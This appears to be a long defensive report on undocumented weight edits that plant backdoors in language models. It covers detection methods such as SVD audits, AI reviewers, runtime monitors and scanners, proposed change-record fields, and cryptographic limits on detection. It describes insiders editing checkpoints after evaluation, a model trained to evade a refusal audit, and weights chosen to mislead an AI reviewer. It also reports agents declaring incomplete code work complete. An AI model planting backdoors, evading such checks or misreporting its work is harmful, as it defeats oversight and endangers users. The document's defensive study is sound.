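*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes weight edits as much cheaper than data poisoning because they need only a handful of examples and little computing. This is true for attackers who would otherwise need to retrain a model themselves. It is less convincing for attackers who post documents on the web and wait for a company to train on them, since they pay nothing for the training.

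An insider can edit a finished checkpoint alone. One person can also post poisoned documents, but many others handle the data and the model before release, and any of them might notice a problem.

Timing may be the greatest advantage of a weight edit for an attacker. Poisoned data has to be added before training ends, so the backdoor it creates is already in the model when evaluators test it. An attacker can edit the weights after the final evaluation, while engineers are quantizing the model or copying it to the servers that will run it. Repeating the benchmarks on the released file would probably catch crude sabotage, but it could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

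The IAPS ranking is reasonable for an attacker with no access to the company, because anyone can publish text on the web but few people can change a frontier company's checkpoints. The ranking looks different for an insider, or for an intruder who already has access to the weights. Such an attacker could poison the next training run and hope the backdoor survives, or edit the finished model and test the result the same day. A company that builds on downloaded models is exposed to both attacks, since the supplier could have edited the weights or trained them on poisoned data.

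## Can a reviewer find an undocumented edit in the weights?

A reviewer who has a trusted copy of the parent model can find any edit by subtracting its weights from those of the model under review, but must still work out what the edit does. A reviewer without the parent has to judge whether several billion weights look wrong with nothing to compare them to, which is much harder. Most of the research on either case is about backdoors introduced by training, so it is only indirect evidence about weight edits.

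### Recognizing a known kind of edit

Some edits leave a pattern in the weight difference that a program can measure. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix D into rank-one parts:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

All the vectors have length 1. The u vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the v vectors. The numbers σ, called singular values, give the size of each part, with the largest first. The strongest part's share of the whole difference is

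E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If a weight change has singular values of 3 and 1, E is 0.9. A rank-one edit has only one part, so E is 1. A change spread evenly over hundreds of parts has an E close to 0.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) used this measure to look for models whose refusals had been removed, usually by directional ablation. A high E does not prove this, because harmless edits can also have low rank, and an edit that strengthens refusals can look like one that removes them. The audit therefore also runs the parent and edited models on harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, it measures the gap between the two groups of internal vectors along the parent's refusal direction, then divides the edited model's gap by the parent's. The ratio is near 1 if refusals are intact and falls toward 0 as they disappear. The ratio can miss edits made with tools such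 as Heretic, which may remove several directions at once, but E usually detects those edits.

Hurtado tested the combined score on 57 public models without refusals and 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and similar models. The score caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless models. When Hurtado set the threshold using other model families, the score caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The harmless group included no models with strengthened refusals, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

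The audit also depends on having a suitable parent for comparison. It still worked when Hurtado compared an edited chat model with its base model instead of the chat model it came from. But an uploader who can choose the parent can name the edited model itself, which makes the difference zero and the ratio 1, so the model passes. The audit also missed the edit in both of Hurtado's attempts at naming another model that had already lost its refusals.

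### Comparing a change with its brief

Hurtado's audit looks for one known kind of change, but a company receiving an updated model usually wants to know whether the update does anything the company didn't ask for. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether an AI system could tell this from a one-page summary of the weight difference and a brief of a few sentences stating what the update should do.

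The experiment used Gemma 3 270M, which Bulut first trained to write code. A supplier then supposedly improved the model's code for web requests. According to the brief, the update should change nothing else, and in particular not where requests go. In the main backdoored version, a secret phrase in the prompt made the model write code that sent its request to a different address, with the ending ".invalid" instead of ".test".

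A fixed script produced the summary without running any text through either model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one, and the script applied the same scoring step to parts of the weight difference. The page has two tables of 40 rows each:

- One table covers the strongest singular vectors of the changes in every layer, along with the most changed neurons, and lists the tokens that align with them.
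- The other takes tokens from the answers to six example tasks and passes each through the last feed-forward block, with the old weights and then the new ones. It lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

Any fine-tuning changes many scores, so Bulut also trained clean versions for comparison. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the update raised the score for "invalid" at the token "test", which none of 22 clean versions did. The page cannot show the trigger, because the script checks single tokens, not the conditions under which the model writes them.

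GPT-6 Astra read the page, the brief and the example tasks, with no tools. It listed up to three findings and estimated the probability that the update had a security-relevant effect that the brief did not cover. A probability above 50% counted as a flag. Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test models.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the backdoor. When Bulut removed those rows, Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, and when Bulut removed the same number of other rows, Astra flagged 41.

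Astra's results also depended on the brief. When the brief allowed this redirect, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models, but when it allowed a redirect to some other address, Astra flagged 42. A detector that looks only for unusual weights could not tell these cases apart, since the weights are the same in both. But the method assumes that the brief is correct, so an attacker who can rewrite the brief can make the backdoor look intended.

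Even a false alarm rate of 2.2% would be a burden if backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor of this kind, Astra would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct one, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

### How much did reading the weights add?

Bulut compared Astra with a rule-based script that reads the same page and looks for a new word in a web address. He also tried a test that runs the models and takes only 12 forward passes. The old and new models each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a program lists the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. Either Astra or another short script then reads the list.

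| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Rule-based script, weight summary | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | Not reported |
| Astra, test that runs the models | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Script, test that runs the models | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

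The rule-based script found as many backdoors as Astra but raised more false alarms. Bulut's main comparison also covered other briefs and other kinds of clean model. In that comparison, Astra's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and should not flag) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Producing the summary seems to be most of the task, though Astra can read a brief in plain language and explain its finding.

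Running the models found more than reading the weights, even though the example tasks did not contain the trigger. The backdoor had also slightly raised the probability of the wrong address on ordinary requests. Chance could explain the difference between 46 and 40, but not the difference on adapters, which are small sets of extra matrices that a developer trains without changing the original weights. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention blocks, so the table about the last feed-forward block was empty.

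Other methods can find backdoors in adapters from the weights. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) measured the concentration of singular values and similar statistics in 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They report 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives, compared with 80% accuracy for calling every adapter clean. These statistics show that an adapter is unusual, but unlike Bulut's summary they don't show what it does, so a reviewer could not compare the result with a brief.

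Bulut's method was also much weaker on backdoors that the summary was not designed to show. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address. It flagged only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another AI system proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and Astra found 2 of the 16 models with these changes. In a small test on a model with a billion weights, Astra found all 9 of the original backdoors and flagged none of 27 clean models.

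All these backdoors came from gradient training on poisoned examples, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to weight edits. Direct edits could be harder to find because ROME and MEMIT usually change feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, so Bulut's table about the last block would be empty, as it was for the adapters. They could also be easier to find, because a rank-one edit has a single direction to look up, without the many incidental changes that training makes. A useful next experiment would apply the same review to direct edits, both harmless and malicious.

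### Watching for the change while the model runs

A company can also use a weight difference to decide what to watch for after release. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest u vectors of the difference in two matrices per layer, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Their method, WeightWatch, measures how closely the model's internal vectors align with each of these directions on every input, and keeps the lowest and highest values seen so far. It raises an alarm when an input produces a value outside the range for any direction.

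WeightWatch is based on the idea that a backdoor pushes a model's internal vectors in a direction that is rare for ordinary inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on 13 models with trained-in backdoors. Depending on the model, it caught between 44% and 100% of triggered responses the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. When WeightWatch also removed the suspicious component from the internal vectors, the attack success rate fell to zero in 9 of the 13 models.

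False alarms become rarer as the method processes more inputs. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have already set the range for a direction, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum is at most 1/n, and so is the chance that it sets a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 20 × 2 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The measured rates show that the method can perform well with fewer inputs.

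WeightWatch widens its range after each alarm to include the new value, so it may miss a second use of the same trigger. Somebody therefore has to investigate the first alarm. The monitor also detects a backdoor only when someone uses it, which could be too late if a single response does serious harm.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the strongest directions to study popular open chat models. They found signs that developers had trained particular models on marketing strategies, equation solving and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several of these findings for OLMo, whose developers publish their training data. This use of the method is closer to what a reviewer of an unexplained change needs, because it gives the reviewer topics to test without having to guess the trigger.

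In principle, the method should suit a rank-one edit, which always changes a matrix's output along one direction. This is an inference from the formula, since all the changes in the study came from gradient training. Access to the parent model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed a model's weights instead of their difference from the parent's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

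### Judging a single file

Without the parent model for comparison, a reviewer cannot separate the edit from everything that training put into the model. In Bulut's earlier experiments, an AI system that was given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune of the same model picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output but did not call it a backdoor unless it found the trigger.

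Goworek and colleagues also used pairs in their sabotage test. Even the open model Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly in 23 of 28 attempts when the sabotage had been part of training from the start.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether auditors can find direct weight edits in a single file. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, for up to two hours, with tools to inspect the weights and run the model. Of the 217 checkpoints, 114 contained a backdoor in a few neurons and 103 were unedited public models. The auditors received no parent model for comparison and no hint about the trigger or its location.

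| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

These are good results for auditors with so little information. When either auditor flagged a model, it was usually right, and a company could treat the flag as a reason to investigate. But Astra never declared a model clean, and Opus 5.5 cleared 47 backdoored models, so neither could give a company much confidence in a model it didn't flag.

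The 114 edited checkpoints are also all variants of three base models, which limits their variety. Only 6 were purely closed-form edits, and gradient training had refined the other 108. The test is still much closer to the problem of undocumented weight edits than tests on fully fine-tuned models are. Zeng and colleagues also turned the auditors' observations into automatic checks that compare the sizes of each neuron's weights with those of its neighbors and don't require the parent model.

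### Inferring and reversing a changed fact

When an edit changes a fact, a reviewer can sometimes recover the new answer from the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues made 600 edits with known answers and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. Each time, they gave the model the same meaningless input and trained some of its other weights until it produced the edit's new answer. They then tested the method on edits they had not used in training.

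They also tried to undo edits. An edit often makes its fact unusually prominent, so they split the edited matrix into rank-one parts and deleted the strongest ones. The table shows how often each method succeeded. A reversal counts as successful if the model's next token matched the one it gave before the edit.

| Model and editing method | New answer inferred | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
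| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 1.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 2.8% | 64% |

The paper's headline figures of 99% and 94% come from an old model and the simplest editing method. Inference fails almost completely on AlphaEdit, probably because it makes the new answer less prominent. Reversing AlphaEdit is possible but requires deleting much more of the matrix. For GPT-2 XL, the best result came after deleting 475 of the matrix's 1,600 parts, compared with 11 for ROME. The reversal figures also come from the best of many settings, which a reviewer could not identify without knowing the original answers.

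Inference is also limited in practice because the 600 practice edits started from the same unedited model as the test edits, and a reviewer who has that model can find the change by subtracting its weights from the edited model's. The method may therefore be most useful after the reviewer has found that a matrix changed and wants to know which answer the change produces. Finding an edit of unknown type in a file of unknown origin would need further work.

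Youssef and colleagues also looked for a sign that a matrix had been edited at all. They deleted between 0 and 15 of its strongest parts and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary text. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited matrices and 1.37 with unedited ones, and Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. A reviewer cannot tell from these averages how often the test would misjudge a single file.

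Deleting the strongest parts can also remove useful edits along with a harmful one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, instead weaken individual entries of the singular vectors. They train a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, so that the model loses the chosen edits while its other internal vectors change as little as possible. In a test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model kept its answers for 74% of the edits it was supposed to keep, compared with 21% after deleting the strongest parts.

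Selective reversal assumes that someone has already identified the harmful facts and that the model has a moderate number of edits. A company that kept the parent model would not need this method, because it could restore the parent and repeat the edits it wanted. The method is more useful to someone who downloaded a model and has no clean copy.

### Searching for leaked training data

Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors in a single model without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on three regularities in backdoored models:

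- They tend to memorize the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, and can repeat parts of them when someone prompts them with the special markers of their chat format.
- When the trigger appears, the model pays attention to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often work too.

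The scanner first extracts memorized text, then picks out suspicious pieces and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs only forward passes. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-positive rate. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses.

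*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Microsoft's scanner, describes extracting whole poisoned examples, including the trigger and the target response. But not every trained-in backdoor leaks so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 unprompted outputs related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The test is evidence against relying on leaks alone, but it sampled short outputs and did not run the full scanner.

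A directly edited model may have no poisoned examples to leak, because it can't have memorized examples it was never trained on. This is an inference, since Microsoft's announcement describes no tests on direct edits. The scanner's other two signs could still appear, because they depend on how the model responds to the trigger. But the scanner uses leaked text to choose which triggers to try, so it might never try the right one.

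### Attackers who know the method

An insider who edits a company's model may also know how the company checks it. In the clearest test of this situation, by Hurtado, the attacker evaded the audit. Hurtado trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to avoid detection while still answering harmful requests. The model's measure E fell to 0.29 and its refusal ratio rose to 1.82, so both looked normal, but a separate AI system judged its responses to all 20 held-out harmful prompts unsafe. The model also kept most of its ability, scoring 58% on MMLU, compared with 59% for the original.

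The test covered one model family at one size, and the attacker used gradient training, so it does not show that a closed-form edit could evade the audit as easily. In six ordinary fine-tunes, E stayed high even as the models stopped refusing, so the evasion took deliberate effort.

| Method | Parent needed? | Changes in the tests | Attacker who knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtado's audit | Yes | Public models without refusals | Succeeded |
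| Bulut's review against a brief | Yes | Trained-in backdoors | Not tested |
| WeightWatch | Yes, for consistent results | Trained-in backdoors | Hurtado's attacker defeated a measure based on the same decomposition |
| AI audits by Zeng and colleagues | No | Backdoors in a few neurons | Nobody tuned the edits against the auditors |
| Inference and reversal by Youssef and colleagues | Only to prepare the inference | Changed facts | Not tested, but AlphaEdit already defeats the inference |
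| Microsoft's scanner | No | Trained-in backdoors | Microsoft's announcement describes no such test |

Bulut also raises the untested possibility that a supplier could choose weights whose summary misleads an AI reviewer. The supplier controls the weights, which determine the text of the summary that the reviewer reads.

Detection methods that an informed attacker could evade are still useful to a company, because they catch careless edits and force attackers to do more work. But a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no undocumented edits, and it is weaker evidence if many employees can run the same checks before submitting a model.

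### The theoretical limit

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no practical detector could find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key slightly alter any application to get the answer they want.

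They prove separate results for a reviewer who can only query the model and one who can read all its weights.

| | Reviewer can only query the model | Reviewer can read all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve |
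| Models covered | Classifiers from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features |
| Guarantee | No efficient reviewer can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with the training data |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test cannot distinguish two kinds of network if it flags both at nearly the same rate. For example, a test that flags 2% of networks without a backdoor would also flag about 2% of backdoored ones, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a backdoor. Under a different assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative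 numbers with zero.

The stronger guarantee does not cover large language models. The Random Fourier Features method trains only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer's random weights fixed. A language model has many layers, and training normally changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem does not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, and the audits by Zeng and colleagues found many of them. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a detector that works on every kind of network.

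Backdoors from poisoned data are easier to analyze in that a defender may be able to learn the trigger rule by repeating the attacker's method. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the answers attached to poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize triggers from those examples, a defender can learn the rule by running the same training on a similar set. The defender needs the weights and no more labeled examples than the attacker used. This was consistent with Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, in which no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

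The argument leaves out how the defender would get examples of the trigger. Its limited assurance also does not extend to direct weight edits, because someone who writes a rule into the weights does not need the model to learn it through training.

A reviewer who has the parent model can subtract its weights from the modified model's and see that the file has changed. The theorem about reading weights does not rule this out, because it compares a backdoored network with honestly trained networks in general, not with a particular saved copy. But for the backdoors in the query result, Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a reviewer who reads the whole modified model cannot efficiently find an input on which it behaves differently from the parent. The reviewer could therefore know that someone had changed the model and still be unable to find out by testing what the change does.

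This makes it important to know where a model's weights came from. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. They suggest the trainer could instead prove that the training ran correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the program and the data. A weight edit is usually far easier to account for than a training run. A company with a trusted parent model can reject any unexplained difference from it without showing that the difference is harmful.

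## What should be written down about a weight edit?

A company can reject unexplained weight differences only if its engineers document the legitimate ones. A change record states the purpose of a weight edit, the method used, who was responsible and the measured effect. The ten fields below are a proposal, not an existing requirement.

The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B is a good case to try them on because Takehi and colleagues released so much material about it. Other people soon used the study's logs and networks. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, examined the Go network and found hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked out the arithmetic of the Qwen edit.

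Each of the two matrices that GPT-6 Astra edited has 3,584 columns of 1,024 weights. Let wⱼ be one column and u the direction associated with looping, scaled to length 1. Astra changed 64 columns in each matrix to

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u, with α = 6

With α at 6, a component of size a along u becomes −5a, so the column now pushes the model away from looping. Setting α to 1 would only remove the component, which is directional ablation.

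| Field | Entry for the Qwen repair | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected effect | Make the model better at mathematics without gradient training | Too broad to test side effects against |
| Parent and edited checkpoint | Qwen3.5-0.8B and the published edited model | None; an outside engineer rebuilt the edited model |
| Code version | All the code Astra ran, with its output | None for this edit |
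| Numerical inputs | u, α and the positions of the 128 columns | None; this formula does not use C |
| Matrices | The second feed-forward matrix in layers 15 and 19 | None |
| Size and rank of the weight difference | 131,072 positions, rank one in each matrix | None; anyone can compute further measures from the published difference |
| Author and approver | Astra, working for four named MIT researchers | No approver, since nobody was releasing a product |
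| AI systems and transcripts | 158 turns, with every prompt and reply | Summaries of Astra's reasoning, not the reasoning itself |
| Evaluations before and after | MATH-500, GSM8K and IFEval | One attempt per budget, thinking mode only, no safety tests |
| How to undo the edit | Go back to the original Qwen3.5-0.8B | None while the original file is available |

### Purpose and checkpoints

The editor has to write down the purpose of the edit, because reviewers can't reliably infer it from the weights. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra the weights of pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless persona, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts but never worked out what that adapter did.

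Before testing the edit, the editor should write down its expected effect, including what should stay the same. For Qwen, the editor could usefully have predicted that fewer answers in thinking mode would reach the token limit and that scores with thinking off would not change. Later tests supported the first prediction but counted against the second. The editor can also use this field to set a limit on the edit's size, as Marasini and colleagues do for each task in WeightBench.

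A name such as Qwen3.5-0.8B does not identify the parent model precisely enough, because a publisher can replace a file and keep its name. The record should give each file's hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. The hash changes if even one weight changes, but it also changes if the same weights are saved in another file format, so it helps to compute a hash for each matrix as well.

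The same change can have very different effects on different parent models. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned 139,750 of Qwen's weights and applied the changes at half strength. With these changes, the original model scored 46.7% on MATH-500, while the model that also had Astra's edit scored 62.2%. Someone with only the file of changes could not tell which score to expect.

### Code and numerical inputs

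*Notes*, a walkthrough of a fast training script for a small language model, points out that the script copies its source code into its log. A weight-editing script could do the same, and should also log the versions of the software libraries it uses.

Code from an AI session needs more care because it may not reproduce the edit when run on its own. Astra's Python session kept the model's weights in memory, so later code could depend on something computed hours earlier. The AI system should therefore finish by writing one script that makes the whole edit from the parent file, and someone should run that script in a new session.

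The numerical inputs are everything else the script needs. For ROME they include the key, the value and C, and for directional ablation they include the direction r. For the Qwen repair they are the 1,024 numbers in u, the strength α and a list of 128 columns, which together take up a few kilobytes. Finding these again would be slow, since by Barry's account Astra found u in 15 minutes but spent about 8 hours choosing the columns and the strength.

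The record should also list the attempts that the editor rejected. Barry gives these scores on practice problems:

| Strength α | Columns edited in each layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | About 9% |
| 1 | All 3,584 | 33% |
| 2 | All 3,584 | 43% |
| 3 | All 3,584 | 48% |
| 6 | 64 | 55% |

An edit along a random direction scored only 12.5%, which is evidence that the direction u matters. But the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is, so a reviewer needs to know how many edits Astra tried. Astra used its last 17 forward passes to retest the finished edit, to guard against this bias.

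Repeating some edits would require much larger inputs. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim (2026) had an AI system write a program that fills 97% of a language model's stored weights with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. Anyone repeating the calculation would need the program and exactly the same text.

### The weight difference

The record should use the exact names in the parent file, because even the location of an edit can be ambiguous. Barry calls the edited matrices "down_proj". TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page where visitors can compare the two models, calls them "ffn_down", the name used in another file format. TabbyML also numbers the model's 24 layers from 0 to 23, so layer 15 is the sixteenth.

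The record should also define its counts. The edit covers 131,072 positions, but Carlos Toledo found 130,188 changed values in an outside check, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026). At the other 884 positions, the change was probably so small that rounding removed it. A reviewer who expected 131,072 changed values might wrongly suspect a fault.

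A count also doesn't show how far each weight moved. A simple measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because u has length 1, this is 6|uᵀwⱼ| for each edited column of Qwen, before rounding. A reviewer can check the recorded size and rank against the files. If a third matrix had changed, or the difference in one matrix had a rank of 50 before rounding, the record would be wrong.

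### People and AI systems

The record should name the person who requested the edit and the person who approved it, even when an AI system did all the work. Other employees then know whom to ask about it, and a manager can see whether anyone besides the edit's author reviewed it.

When an AI makes the edit, the record should include the exact model version, the date, the full transcript and the available tools. Goworek and colleagues note that companies may change their models, so a later attempt with the same prompt could go differently. A hint in the prompt can help the AI make the edit, such as the mention of looping in Astra's prompt. Tools can help too, and Honnibal made a table of them for the MIT experiments because a reader could easily assume that Astra fixed Qwen without running it.

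It also matters whether software enforced the limits or the prompt only stated them. When Goworek and colleagues had two AI systems translate a network into code, they told both not to run it but did not block them from doing so. Another AI agent later checked that they had obeyed. The MIT researchers audited Astra's turns for a similar reason.

According to Maier, the MIT logs contain summaries of Astra's reasoning, and Goworek and colleagues note that the reasoning itself is hidden. A company may not be able to remove this limit from its transcripts. A reviewer can check what Astra ran and the results, but should be more cautious in judging why it chose an edit.

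An AI system could fill in most of the record, but its claim that the work is complete is weak evidence. Rank One Labs' *Agent Refactor Reporting* tested this with ordinary software. The company gave AI agents a finished code change with one check missing, and a log in which an agent had supposedly approved it. When the log showed the old and new code side by side, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. For a large rewrite, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete anyway. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but it is a good reason to attach the exact weight difference to the record rather than rely on an agent's description of it.

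### Evaluations and undoing the edit

A score is hard to interpret without the token limit and the rule for which answers count. In Syed's tests, the model with Astra's edit scored 52.1% on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 6.7% with a limit of about 4,000. Both figures count only answers that the model finished. Syed also reports 15.4% for the unedited model at the shorter limit, but that model finished its reasoning on only one or two of the 500 problems, so the figure must include answers from unfinished reasoning. Comparing 15.4% with 6.7% would make the edit look harmful, but the two figures don't count the same kind of answers.

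The record should also identify the exact files tested. TabbyML recorded the original and edited models on the same prompts with the same random seed, which is good practice. But both were 4-bit copies, and the labels on the page show that TabbyML quantized them in different ways. Some of the difference between the recordings could therefore come from quantization rather than the edit.

The tests should cover everything the model can do, not just what the editor meant to change. The Hugging Face page for RikiyaT's edited model, *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, lists it as accepting images, but the MIT scores cover only mathematics and instruction following.

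In principle, someone could undo the Qwen edit from the edited file and the inputs alone. The edit multiplied each column's component along u by −5, so uᵀwⱼ = −(uᵀwⱼ′)/5, and

wⱼ = wⱼ′ − (6/5)(uᵀwⱼ′)u

This reversal would not work if α were 1, because the edit would have removed the component entirely. Even with α at 6, rounding makes the result slightly inexact. Saving the old values of the changed weights takes about 260 kilobytes and allows an exact reversal. For merging or quantization, which change nearly every weight, the company should keep the whole parent checkpoint.

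Restoring one file may not be enough to undo a weight edit. If engineers have merged the edited checkpoint into another model or trained another model on its answers, the edit's effect can persist in that model. The record should link to every model made from the edited checkpoint.

### Model cards and bills of materials

Companies already publish several kinds of documents about models. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short description of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards are longer reports, usually on a newly released model's abilities and safety tests. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for software bills of materials, added support for AI models in SPDX 3.0 (2024) and CycloneDX 1.5 (2023).

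| Field of the change record | Model cards and system cards | SPDX and CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the edit | Usually the purpose of the model, not of each change | Free text |
| Parent and hashes | Often name the parent; hashes are uncommon | Both |
| Code and numerical inputs | Rarely enough to repeat an edit | General fields for build steps and parameters |
| Matrices, size and rank | No usual place | No dedicated fields; CycloneDX can link to a file of changes |
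| Author and approver | Usually the developer | The author, but no dedicated field for the approver of a weight edit |
| AI transcripts | No usual place | No dedicated field; a link is possible |
| Evaluations | Yes, usually for the released model | Yes, in less detail |
| How to undo the edit | No usual place | The parent's identity, but no instructions |

These formats are mostly designed for models produced by training. In CycloneDX, the field for a model's approach lists five kinds of learning, such as supervised and reinforcement learning, none of which describes a closed-form edit. On Hugging Face, an uploader can mark a model as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version of another, but there is no category for other weight edits, though RikiyaT's page is tagged "weight-space-programming".

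A company could record hashes and parent models in an existing format such as SPDX or CycloneDX, and link to a change record for the rest. The model card could summarize any edit that users would notice. None of these formats requires a separate entry for every weight edit, and whether anyone must fill them in depends on company policy, contracts and law.

### How much to record

Filling in ten fields for every experiment would be too much work. Kim's system added 10,000 facts in a row at 12 milliseconds each, which took about two minutes. It stored them in a separate layer, so they were not weight edits as defined here, but an automated editor could change weights in large batches too. At five minutes per fact, an engineer would need more than 800 hours to fill in the forms. One record for the whole batch, with a file listing the facts in order, would contain the same information.

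Experiments in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, need only a short log that software writes automatically. The log should contain the hashes of the parent and edited checkpoints, the script and its inputs, the time, the user account and any AI transcript. It should be saved from the start, because nobody can recreate a lost transcript if the experiment later turns out to be useful.

The company should be required to keep a full record for any edited checkpoint that it may deploy or use to train another model, including by generating examples or grading the other model's answers. When a checkpoint is used in training, the edit can influence the second model without appearing as a recognizable pattern in its weights, so the record may be the only way to trace the influence back. The simplest rule is to require the full record before anyone copies an edited checkpoint out of the sandbox.

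Routine conversions can use a template. If a company quantizes every release with the same script and settings, software can fill in most fields, and engineers only need to add test results and explain anything unusual. A small weight difference alone doesn't justify the shorter log, since the Qwen repair was small too.

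## How can a company verify that an edit did only what its record says?

An engineer can fill in every field of a change record and still leave out something the edit did. A reviewer other than the engineer can check for omissions by repeating the edit from the record and comparing the result with the edited checkpoint, number by number. This replay check takes little compute for most weight edits, but the reviewer has to start from the right files.

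### Hashes and signatures

A change record identifies files by their hashes. SHA-256, a common method, computes a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to change a file and keep its hash. If the parent file's hash matches the one in the record, the reviewer can treat the file as the one the editor named.

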